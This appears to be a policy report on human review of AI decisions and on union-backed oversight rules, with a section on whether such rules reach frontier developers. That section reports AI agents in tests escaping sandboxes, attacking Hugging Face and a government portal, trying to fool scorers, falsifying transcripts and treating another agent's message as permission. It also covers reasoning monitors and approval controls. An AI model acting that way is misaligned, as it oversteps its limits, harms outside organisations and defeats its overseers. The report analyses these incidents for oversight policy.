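Average performance doesn't show how well reviewers prevent disasters, though. Suppose a utility's software makes 10,000 decisions, of which 100 are wrong and one of those would black out a city. A reviewer who corrects 40 of the wrong decisions and reverses 60 correct ones makes the utility less accurate, but she is still well worth employing if the blackout decision was among the 40. We can't tell from either meta-analysis how often reviewers would catch such an error, and there is no obvious reason to think they are better at noticing rare catastrophic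 errors than ordinary ones.

### Do reviewers correct a biased machine?

Discrimination is one of the unions' main reasons for wanting human review, and two large experiments have tested whether reviewers prevent it.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 Americans to screen résumés for 16 jobs, ranging from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. In each round a participant had four minutes to choose three of five candidates. Four were about equally qualified, two of them white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was plainly unsuitable and served to catch participants who weren't paying attention. In some rounds the participants also saw neutral, moderately biased or severely biased recommendations from a simulated AI.

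With no AI, or with a neutral one, participants chose white and non-white candidates at about the same rate. When the AI recommended only white or only non-white candidates for a high-status job, participants favoured the recommended group about 90% of the time. When the AI was moderately biased, their choices were statistically indistinguishable from its recommendations. Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor shifted towards them in some conditions.

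The experiment's design makes this result somewhat less damaging to human review than it looks. The candidates were equally qualified, so someone who used the AI's advice to break a tie could not have seen that any particular recommendation was wrong. The bias was visible only in the pattern across many choices. The experiment therefore shows that someone who reviews decisions one at a time can pass on a bias she has no way to detect, rather than that people ignore evidence in front of them. Most of the laws on human review put the reviewer in that position.

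The participants were also online volunteers rather than recruiters, though prior hiring experience made no significant difference. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a discriminatory AI or one programmed to be fair. They were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI's advice as the other's.

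Gaudeul and colleagues told a conference that the professionals in their experiment followed the AI's advice in 55% of cases. They rejected nearly half of what the AI suggested, but they did not reject the discriminatory AI's advice more often. According to Green, European guidance warns that if people agree with an algorithm too often, regulators should treat the decisions as fully automated. These professionals would have passed that test easily while doing nothing about the discrimination.

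The European Commission (2025) reports that using the fair AI reduced gender bias but did not eliminate it. An employer who wants fairer decisions may therefore gain more from choosing better software than from asking people to correct worse software.

Some evidence points the other way. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared recruiters searching for candidates by hand, automatic matching, and a mixture of the two on a real recruitment platform. The recruiters' lists were fairer to both sexes than the AI's, and they were fairer when recruiters deliberated more. But recruiters searching by hand were doing the task themselves, not reviewing a machine's attempt at it, and those who deliberated longer may have differed in other ways. The result therefore supports keeping people in charge of the search more than having them approve an AI's output.

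### Approving what an agent does

In all of these experiments, a person considered advice and then acted. An AI agent plans and acts on its own, often across several programs, while the person watches or waits to be asked for approval. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) studied what this demands of people, partly by observing a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on routine research tasks.

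Even a trivial task can give reviewers too much to read. In one study, researchers asked a team of five AI agents which two American cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to answer the question. Checking their work would have meant reading 7,230 words, which takes about half an hour, and the agents could have started several more tasks in that time.

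A correct answer can also hide a faulty procedure. The laboratory asked an agent to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent was supposed to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies. Instead, it used a single fly to represent the group, and that fly happened to be close to the average, so the final numbers passed the test. With a less typical fly, the same method would have given a wrong answer that looked just as tidy. The lead researcher discovered the shortcut only when the team went through the agent's steps.

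He could recognise the shortcut because he knew how the analysis ought to be done. Green notes more generally that organisations adopt algorithms because they outperform people, then ask the same people to check them. Judging someone else's answer can be harder than producing one's own, especially if the method is unfamiliar. A reviewer who doesn't understand what an agent is doing might turn to the agent's explanation of its reasoning, but Passi and Singh warn that such explanations are often incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect. Some models have also behaved deceptively towards their overseers in tests, which is hard to notice for a reviewer who depends on the model's own explanations.

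Better agents make some of this worse. They fail less often, which is a benefit, but like the safety driver who never has to take over the truck, a person who has seen an agent succeed 500 times will find it hard to check the next attempt as closely as the first.

Developers commonly rely on approval requests as a safeguard. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT's agent mode in 2025, it told users that they were "always in control" because the agent would ask permission before consequential actions. Passi and Singh think developers favour these requests because they are easier to add than a usable account of what the agent has done, which would help users tell when to pause it.

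An employer can tell very little from how often people approve these prompts. Suppose an agent makes 100 requests, two of which would do damage. A perfect reviewer approves 98 and stops all the damage, while a person who clicks "yes" without reading approves all 100 and stops none of it. Their approval rates differ by only two percentage points. To tell the two reviewers apart, the employer has to know which requests were bad.

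People can check an agent's work without reading all of it or simply approving it. To check an agent's analysis of how flies walk, the lead researcher looked at a plot of the left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates its legs, so the two lines should rise and fall in opposition. If they don't, an earlier step has gone wrong. This check takes seconds and doesn't depend on the agent's explanation, but it can miss errors. For example, if the agent moves data between two programming languages that start counting from different numbers, every label may shift by one video frame while the plot still looks normal.

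Passi and Singh also recommend deciding in advance which files, tools and accounts an agent can reach. This resembles the ban on independent action in the first draft of SB 1011, and it works even when nobody is paying attention. But someone has to foresee which permissions are dangerous, and an agent with very few permissions may be too limited to be useful.

### Who gets the blame

Green describes a case in which Detroit police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. All three companies behind the technology blamed the people who had used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. The chief himself said the system was wrong 96% of the time. A detective who relies on such a system without checking has done a bad job, but the department's leaders had chosen to give it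 to detectives.

The officers had ended up in what the anthropologist Madeleine Elish called a "moral crumple zone", where blaming the nearest worker protects the organisation that designed or bought the system. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors charged Uber's safety driver but not Uber.

A badly written mandate can put someone in this position. If a nurse has to approve software's decision to deny a patient treatment, the hospital and the vendor can point to her signature, whereas with nobody involved they could blame only each other. Green thinks this arrangement lets institutions promote an algorithm's strengths and then play down its role when challenged. His example is Austria's public employment service, which praised its algorithm for objectivity and precision but called it a mere "second opinion" when people complained.

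One response is to shield reviewers from liability. Khan describes AB 2575, the bill on clinical software that Newsom vetoed, as protecting health workers from liability when an AI system causes harm. Its final wording was narrower and probably better, because it limited companies' ability to use a worker's failure to override the system as a defense but still allowed negligence suits against the worker. A nurse with complete immunity would have less reason to check the software carefully. The narrower rule preserves that reason and gives the hospital and vendor a financial interest in whether she can realistically catch their system's mistakes. They might respond by withdrawing software that does more good than harm, which is a real drawback, but at present they can save money by understaffing the review and then blame the reviewer.

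### Would the unions' conditions help?

A union could accept most of this evidence and reply that it describes the reviewers employers provide now, who are few, rushed, poorly trained and afraid to say no. Passi and Singh come close to agreeing, since they want any organisation that requires oversight to supply "dedicated time, training, and staffing" for it, and to specify who may halt an agent or revoke its passwords. The reply is reasonable, but experiments support some of these conditions better than others.

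Some evidence supports giving reviewers more time. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* links longer deliberation to fairer lists, though it can't establish that the extra time was the cause. Wilson and colleagues gave participants about a minute for each qualified candidate, to imitate the pace of real screening, but they didn't vary the limit, so we don't know whether 20 minutes would have changed the results. More time is unlikely to help if the files don't contain the evidence a reviewer needs.

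There is limited evidence that training helps reviewers catch errors. Parasuraman and Manzey found that automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify the machine's output, although training can reduce it somewhat. When some participants in Wilson's experiment took a test of unconscious racial associations before screening résumés, their choice of candidates who didn't fit racial stereotypes rose by about 13%, but none of the individual comparisons behind that figure was statistically significant. In another experiment, which the researchers describe in *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* (The Parliament Magazine), people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. Training in the underlying job could be more useful than a warning about bias, since Vaccaro and colleagues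 found that people and AI worked best together where the person was better than the AI to begin with.

None of these experiments varied staffing. If extra staff give each reviewer more time per decision, they should help to the extent that more time helps. Having a second person check the same decision may help less than expected. Two reviewers who each miss half of the errors would together miss about a quarter if their misses were unrelated. But if both have read the same persuasive recommendation, they will tend to miss the same errors.

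The experiments also didn't test protection from reprisal. Wilson's participants had no manager to fear and lost nothing by disagreeing with the AI, but they followed it anyway, which suggests that protection can't be enough by itself. It could still be essential in a real hospital, where a nurse who spots an error may keep quiet if the last person to override the software was reprimanded. Online experiments with strangers are poorly suited to testing this.

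Some of the better-supported ideas concern the order and division of the work. Green, otherwise pessimistic, reports that people can make better use of an algorithm if they have to form a preliminary judgement before seeing its answer. The March version of SB 947 came close to this by requiring the reviewer to investigate independently, but the legislature weakened that duty before passing the bill. In *AutoAnalysis*, people and AI also did better when they handled different parts of a task, though this finding was exploratory and the earlier meta-analysis found no significant effect. The *AutoAnalysis* result gives modest support to laws that reserve tasks for people, as Illinois's nursing bill would, provided that legislators reserve the tasks people are better at. Unions, however, have an obvious reason to prefer reserving the tasks that employ the most members.

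Employers could test whether their own reviewers catch errors. Green would require a government agency to show evidence that its proposed oversight works, and to obtain public approval, before it uses an algorithm for important decisions. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine want the EU's AI Act to require tests of human oversight. A hospital could run such a test by adding known errors to the recommendations its nurses review and counting how many they catch, as airports test screeners by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of luggage. The hospital would have to keep the planted errors from reaching patients and also count the good recommendations that nurses wrongly rejected.

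None of the California bills on human review included a test like this. A union that asked for one would take a risk, because if the nurses missed most of the planted errors, the hospital could cite the result as a reason to stop paying for the review.

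## Do any of these rules reach the companies that build frontier models?

A hospital can test whether its nurses catch a clinical program's mistakes, but it has no say in what happens while a developer is training or testing the model behind the program. Several of the most alarming AI failures of 2026 happened while models from OpenAI and Anthropic were being trained or tested.

### Four incidents

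In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could break into software. The AI agents in these tests were supposed to have no access to the internet and no contact with one another. They got around both limits, broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems, and then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces most of this activity to a research model the company never intended to release.

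OpenAI let two people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the automated scorer. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and did not examine how the company had responded. OpenAI could redact their report, though METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted.

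The Australian case came a month earlier. In an internal test of an agent's abilities, OpenAI's research team had asked it to look into public medical spending. Australia's Medicare statistics portal blocked the agent from some of the information, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. On 18 June the agent got around the restriction, opened non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. The company didn't discover the breach until 11 August, and it took another 30 days to tell the Australian government, by emailing a public mailbox.

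Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models, one of them internal, had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April. Malicious software from one model ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got around limits on its internet access and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI stopped the run and paused much of its other work with its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The incident was much smaller than the July attack, but it happened after OpenAI had strengthened its controls.

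The table shows whether four kinds of human-in-the-loop rule would have covered each incident. It assumes that SB 1011, the California bill on utilities, and SB 947, the law on automated dismissals, were both in force, although SB 1011 never passed and employers don't have to comply with SB 947 until July 2027.

| Incident | Driver-in bill | SB 947 | SB 1011, April version | Typical union contract |
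|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack | No: no vehicle | No: nobody faced discipline or dismissal | No: OpenAI is not a utility | No: the test did not change union members' jobs |
| Medicare portal | No: no vehicle | No: the agent was looking up spending figures | No: the bill covered Californian utilities | No: the portal's staff had not adopted the agent |
| Anthropic's three breaches | No: no vehicle | No: the tests did not concern anyone's employment | No: even if a victim were a utility, the bill covered only AI that the utility itself used | No: a contract binds the employer that signed it, not an outside developer |
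| Training run of 20 September | No: no vehicle | No: training a model is not a decision about an employee | No: training a model is not a utility operation | No: a clause on workplace tools does not cover a training run |

### Rules for jobs and services

All of these rules build on something a government or a union already regulates. A driver-in bill applies to commercial vehicles on public roads, whose drivers already need a licence. SB 947 applies when an employer disciplines or dismisses someone, and SB 1011 would have used the state's existing power over utilities. A union contract covers an employer's dealings with the union's members. Training a language model requires no occupational licence, delivers no regulated service and involves no decision about an employee. Hugging Face was not OpenAI's worker, patient or customer in July, so it had none of the relationships that these rules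 protect.

OpenAI is also a Californian employer, so if it let an agent choose which engineers to dismiss, SB 947 would require a person to corroborate the choice. That might save an engineer's job, but the agent could keep working in the company's research systems as before.

California's rules for automated trucks come closest to covering development, because a manufacturer must test with a safety driver before it can test without one. A legislature could similarly require AI companies to test new agents under close supervision before giving them internet access. But a truck reaches the public road only when someone takes it there, whereas OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face from a test that was meant to be sealed off. A permit requirement for internet access would not have covered that test, because nobody expected the agents to get online.

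The European Union's AI Act has a similar limit. It requires companies that build high-risk systems to make human oversight possible, but it exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or enters service, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. California's SB 53 does cover frontier developers. It requires them to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but not to have a person approve what they train.

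OpenAI made a similar distinction between customers and its own research. It ran the July tests without the protections it applies to its public products, partly to see what the models could do. It later found that using ChatGPT's usual instructions and software in the same kind of test could cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The models therefore had the weakest protections in OpenAI's own research, which the unions' rules don't cover.

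### How much of the development work AI does

Internal use is also growing quickly. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February.

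OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

The companies measured all of this themselves, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led. The share of code is a poor guide to who is in charge, because one line that changes how a model is trained can matter more than a thousand lines of routine testing. Anthropic's 26% covers work that Claude did under human supervision. OpenAI's system also works under human direction, and the company says people still set its research priorities. A person still had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the system completed successfully, according to Help Net Security's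 *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

Independent evidence also suggests that people remain necessary. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

A law that merely required "human involvement" in frontier development would require nothing new, since people are already involved. It is harder to say whether they can refuse. An engineer who checks Claude's code may have 80 changes to review in a day and a manager who wants them merged by evening. None of the union-backed rules gives her the time, information or protection from reprisals that SB 1011 would have given someone doing the same job at a power company.

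### What Google DeepMind's staff want

A union contract could cover frontier development if the workers who do it were covered by one. No frontier AI company has a recognised union yet, and staff at Google DeepMind in London hope theirs will be the first, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*.

In May 2026, DeepMind staff in the Communication Workers Union (CWU) voted 98% in favour of seeking recognition, according to The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026). Fortune (2026) noted that there had been no vote among DeepMind's general staff, so the result does not show how widely they support recognition.

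The company refused to recognise the CWU and its partner, Unite, for bargaining over its staff's "pay, hours and holiday", but offered talks through a public mediation body, according to Morningstar's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*. After the talks, staff felt that management was ignoring them. On 12 November the unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that handles such disputes, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which relays a WIRED report. The ballot had not yet taken place at the start of December.

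It is not entirely clear whom the union would represent. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, gives the number as 1,200 employees in London, while Bot Mutiny describes roughly 1,000 staff in "product-focused roles". If Bot Mutiny's description is right, the union may not cover some of the researchers who train new models.

The organisers mainly object to how militaries use Google's AI. According to Computer Weekly, they want Google to end its use by Israel and the American military, restore a promise not to build AI for weapons or surveillance, create an independent ethics body, and give individuals the right to refuse work on moral grounds. In WIRED's *Google DeepMind Workers Vote to Unionize Over Military AI Deals*, one employee also mentioned some assurance about layoffs that automation makes possible.

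Most of these demands concern deployment, but a researcher could invoke the right to refuse work on a training run she thought was dangerous. That right would protect only her own refusal, so the company could still give the work to a colleague or, increasingly, to an AI agent.

Sofia Liguori, who helped to organise the union before she resigned in October, disagrees with the usual account of AI risk. According to HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*, she thinks the danger comes from people who choose to use AI without limits, and that talk of "rogue" models excuses executives from responsibility. She also objected that Google's military contracts did not require human oversight of automated decisions to kill. But such a requirement would apply to how customers use AI, and would not have affected the agents at OpenAI.

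Even a successful ballot might not let staff bargain over what the company builds. According to Steinhorn, DeepMind's lawyers argue that employees can negotiate over holiday pay and hours but not over which contracts and technologies they work on. The lawyers seem to be right about what the company can be forced to discuss, because the British procedure for compulsory recognition covers pay, hours and holidays, and anything more needs the employer's agreement. American law also covers working conditions, but employers there generally don't have to bargain over the basic direction of the business.

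The staff have also discussed a "research strike", in which they would stop doing work that significantly improved products such as Gemini, Google's chatbot. DeepMind's researchers are hard to replace, and Steinhorn reports that the company worries a good deal about losing them. Such a strike could slow a frontier developer directly, which no rule about truck drivers can do. But nobody has tried it, and it would be less effective if AI could do more of the research. Some of the organisers told Steinhorn that they want a union now, before companies can claim that researchers are replaceable too.

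Elsewhere at Google, unions have even less power. Google's parent company, Alphabet, does not recognise the Alphabet Workers Union, which American staff formed in 2021. The union has, however, negotiated agreements for contractors. In November 2026 another British union, Prospect, won access to Google's staff across the UK (Kelly, 2026, *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win*). The agreement lets Prospect hold meetings and recruit among about 7,000 people but excludes DeepMind, according to UA.News' *Google to grant union access to 7,000 employees*. Prospect wants staff to have more say over pay, flexible work and the introduction of AI, so its interest in AI is similar to that of other office unions.

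### Employees who act on their own

Staff at AI companies can put pressure on their employer without a union. Computer Weekly notes that Google withdrew from Maven, an American military AI project, in 2019 after employees protested. But in 2026 the company agreed to let the Defense Department use its models for classified work, although more than 600 employees opposed it. A company can more easily reverse a concession to protesters than one written into a union contract. Protesting without a union is also riskier. In 2024 Google fired 28 employees after protests against its cloud computing contract with Israel.

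Liguori had more success against secrecy. When she resigned, she published DeepMind's employment agreement for researchers, which bars them for life from disparaging the company. Steinhorn says DeepMind is now looking to amend the clause, including for people who have already signed it. *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026), an article on the Polish technology site Spider's Web, reports that some DeepMind employees have demanded a right to warn the public about dangerous AI.

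A right to warn would help if a company silenced people who saw a danger, but that does not seem to be what went wrong at OpenAI. In late May, one of its teams noticed that an agent was using a message board and that agents had reached the internet without permission. When a security incident began on 5 July, the leaders handling it did not understand how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone was afraid to speak. The team lacked a rule about who had to be told and who could stop the tests.

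### A legal duty of human approval

A legislature could write that rule. The simplest version would require a developer to get a named person's approval before starting a frontier training run or a dangerous test.

Requiring a signature would have changed very little in July. OpenAI's staff had chosen to run the tests, and they restarted them after the security team had dealt with the problem it knew about. At either point, the person signing would have thought the tests were safe. The attack on Hugging Face began a few days after the restart.

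The approval would be more useful if the law specified what the approver had to see first. Suppose that before approving the restart of a test after a security incident, she had to read a list of every sign of unauthorised behaviour that any team had recorded. The list would have included the observations from May, and she might have refused. She might also have approved the restart, since such signs are much easier to interpret after an attack.

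Requiring a person to approve every action would fail for the reasons that Passi and Singh found with smaller groups of agents. At 30 seconds each, reviewing the 70,000 messages and files from July would take one person about 15 full working weeks. METR had around 1,300 extremely long transcripts of individual agents' work to analyse, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that it called "often-unreliable". The agents under review had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, so even a careful reviewer could have been misled.

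A more practical rule would require approval only when an agent was about to go beyond its task, for example by entering another organisation's system. In the Australian case, the agent would have had to stop and ask for approval when the portal refused its request. But the law would bind OpenAI, not the agent, and both in July and on 20 September agents got past limits that OpenAI had set. OpenAI could comply only if its technical controls could keep an agent from proceeding until somebody answered.

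An approval rule would also need to specify that a person gives the permission, through a channel that no agent can write to. In July one agent hesitated because it recognised that attacking Hugging Face was unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board, and the first treated this as permission and carried on.

Shutting down an agent should not require human approval, but restarting it should, because by then there is time to think. Under OpenAI's new procedure, the most severe alerts page researchers and security engineers, who should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The company eventually wants its monitoring system to shut down such activity without waiting for anyone. A law that required human approval of every automated decision could interfere with this, just as the first draft of SB 1011 might have stopped a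 gas valve from closing in an earthquake.

Faster monitoring might have made more difference than any approval. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI's systems failed to alert the researchers running the tests. The company had software that could read its models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not use it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. It made that estimate afterwards, when it knew what to look for, so the software might have given less warning in practice.

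Legislators would also have to decide which work the duty covered. If it covered every experiment, a company that ran hundreds a week would approve most of them without much thought. If it covered only the largest training runs, it would not apply to the July attack, which came from a test. A threshold based on what the model can do seems better. OpenAI already uses one for its own monitoring. It now requires monitoring in all training and tests that give tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the July tests.

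A duty that applied only to developers would not cover tests of these models by other organisations. OpenAI has described one such test, which the UK's AI Security Institute began on 25 July. In it, models from OpenAI and another company sometimes went beyond the scope of the test, though they did so in a controlled imitation of a real network.

Outsiders would have to be able to check that the company had complied. Australia did not learn for 84 days that an agent had entered its portal, and its own systems had failed to detect the entry. METR wants AI companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and to investigate the most serious, ideally through independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Those records would help a regulator see whether the person who approved a run had known about earlier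 incidents. They would also make it harder for a company to blame that person for a decision it had given them no means to make well.

### Has any union asked for this?

No union appears to have asked for a law that requires a person to approve frontier training runs or the actions of AI companies' internal agents. The AFL-CIO wants systems tested before and during use and companies held liable for harm, and the organisers at DeepMind told colleagues that they want "a say in how AI is developed and deployed". Either position could later grow to include a demand for human approval.

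In 2024 the actors' union SAG-AFTRA urged Governor Newsom to sign SB 1047, a broader bill that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down, including during training. Newsom vetoed it. The bill did not require anyone's approval before training began, and others had developed it, but SAG-AFTRA's support shows that unions can take an interest in how companies build these models.

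These rules seldom reach the companies that build frontier models, because unions use their money and political influence to address their members' problems, and few of their members work on such models. According to Steinhorn, only 3.7% of Americans in computer and mathematical jobs belong to a union.

A union inside an AI company could ask for a clause that protects anyone who stops a training run in good faith, a more modest goal than a new law. OpenAI said the pauses there caused "significant cost and delays", so a researcher who halted a run over a false alarm might well fear for her job. American employers have to bargain over discipline, so a union could probably raise the clause even if the company refused to discuss what it trained. At DeepMind, compulsory bargaining would cover only pay, hours and holidays, so Google could decline to discuss the clause.

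## Would slower deployment slow the development of frontier models?

Human-in-the-loop requirements could slow OpenAI and Anthropic even if the rules don't mention them. Employers that have to pay for human review may buy less AI, and developers that earn less may spend less on their next model. But a cost that is large for a hospital may have only a tiny effect on a developer's research budget.

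### What a careful review costs

Suppose an insurer pays $0.05 for a model to process a claim and pays a reviewer $40 an hour to check the result. Each claim then costs $0.05 for the model, plus a reviewing cost of $40 divided by the number of claims she reviews in an hour.

| Claims reviewed per hour | Time per claim | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|
| No review | None | $0.05 |
| 600 | 6 seconds | $0.12 |
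| 60 | 1 minute | $0.72 |
| 10 | 6 minutes | $4.05 |

A six-minute review makes a claim 81 times as expensive to process as it would be with no review. A six-second review adds only seven cents, which would hardly discourage anyone from automating, but it gives the reviewer barely enough time to open the file. A review cheap enough not to slow deployment is therefore cursory.

Even a careful review might not stop the insurer from automating, because a clerk working alone could still cost more. If that clerk handles four claims an hour, each costs $10, so the insurer saves almost $6 per claim by using the model and paying for the review. The mandate would do more to discourage uses that nobody would have paid a person for. A shop might spend five cents to have a model read each customer's email for signs of a late delivery, but it wouldn't spend $4.05 to have each one reviewed as well.

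The developer receives only five cents of that $4.05. Wages make up nearly all of the cost, so the insurer has good reason to pay for a better model if it saves the reviewer time. Suppose a model that costs $0.50 per claim sets out its evidence so clearly that she can check 12 claims an hour instead of ten. Each claim then costs $3.83, 22 cents less than before, and the developer earns ten times as much per claim. A mandate could therefore increase what some employers spend on frontier models, even if they automated fewer cases.

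Requiring human review could also shield the leading developers from cheaper rivals. Some investors worry that open-source companies will take business from Anthropic with cheaper tools, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*. But an employer that spends $4 on the review has very little reason to care about saving three or four cents on the model.

Nobody seems to have measured how much employers cut back on AI when they have to pay for review, so any estimate of the effect on developers has to start from invented numbers.

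### From lost use to lost revenue

Suppose human-in-the-loop mandates cover 5% of customers' use of a developer's models, and the cost of review eliminates 30% of that use. The developer loses 1.5% of its revenue. If its revenue would otherwise triple every year, it reaches any given level about five days later than without the mandates. If the mandates cover half of all use, the developer loses 15% of its revenue and the delay is about 54 days.

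The delay in days is 365 × ln(1/(1 − *loss*)) / ln(*g*), where *g* is the number of times revenue multiplies in a year. The same loss delays a slow-growing company for much longer:

| Revenue growth in a year | Delay from a 1.5% loss | Delay from a 15% loss |
|---|---|---|
| 13 times | 2 days | 23 days |
| 3 times | 5 days | 54 days |
| 2 times | 8 days | 86 days |
| 1.2 times | 30 days | 325 days |

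The faster rates in this table are realistic at the moment. OpenAI expects its revenue to triple in 2027, to $105 billion, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue in the year to September 2026 was about 13 times that of the year before. But Anthropic's quarter-on-quarter growth has slowed from 144% to about 47%, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. If growth keeps slowing, a mandate would cause a longer delay, though by then developers may already have built the models that worry people most.

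The rules that unions have won so far probably cover less than 5% of frontier model use. Much of Anthropic's growth comes from businesses that use Claude to write software and handle office work, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). None of these rules requires anyone to review code, and requiring drivers in trucks affects driving software rather than Claude or ChatGPT. Dismissal decisions are serious but rare. A company with 10,000 employees may dismiss a few hundred people a year, while its programmers could easily use a model that many times in an hour. To cover half of all use, legislators would have to regulate programming and ordinary office work.

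Anthropic faces bigger risks to its revenue than a 1.5% loss. Its five largest customers provide about a quarter of its revenue, so losing an average one of them would reduce revenue by about 5%, more than three times as much. The company also estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue this year came from customers it later found were breaking its usage policies (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*).

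Among other simplifications, these calculations assume that every use earns the developer the same amount. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) explains that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay for each use. But a monthly subscriber pays the same price even if she uses the model less.

They also assume that revenue drops once and then grows as fast as before. A mandate that covered the newest products, such as agents that run a whole process by themselves, might lower the growth rate instead. If revenue multiplied by 2.7 each year instead of 3, the company would be about 35 days behind after one year and 105 days after three.

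Another assumption is that no other customer wants the computing power that the insurer stops using. Anthropic says that demand for its models has consistently exceeded its supply of computing power, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). As long as that is true, another customer can take the insurer's place and Anthropic may lose no revenue.

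### Who pays for the next model?

A delay in revenue delays the next model only if developers pay for their research out of sales, and OpenAI mostly can't. In the third quarter of 2026, it had revenue of about $10 billion and an operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* that the Financial Times put the loss at $13.5 billion. Even on the lower figure, OpenAI spent more than $2 for every dollar it earned and needed investors' money to cover the difference.

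A developer may increase its spending even when revenue falls short of its projections, as OpenAI recently did. In late November, OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion, the same as two months earlier, and its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). That shortfall is larger than the loss from a mandate covering half of all use in the example above. Yet OpenAI's spending accelerated sharply in the second half of the year, and it is on track to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, according to unnamed sources in The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026).

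Some of that cash may be replacing the missing revenue, and a company can't easily cancel chips it ordered a year ago. A shortfall lasting several years might still force OpenAI to make cuts. But if missing its projections by nearly 20% didn't stop its spending from rising, losing 1.5% seems unlikely to.

Anthropic depends more on its customers. It had revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter and an operating loss of only $567 million, which Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes to the cost of extra computing capacity. The two companies' revenues aren't strictly comparable, because Anthropic counts all of its sales through cloud companies while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure was 201% of its revenue in the first half of 2025 and 55% a year later,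 according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). A fall in sales would therefore damage its budget more now than in early 2025.

However, Anthropic also has much more investor money to fall back on. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. In November it sold shares to the public for the first time. Those sales and private sales together raised more than $107 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), though about $2 billion of that went to founders who sold some of their own shares. A 15% loss at the third quarter's pace would cost Anthropic about $2.5 billion a quarter, so the new money alone could cover the loss for ten years if the company spent it on nothing else.

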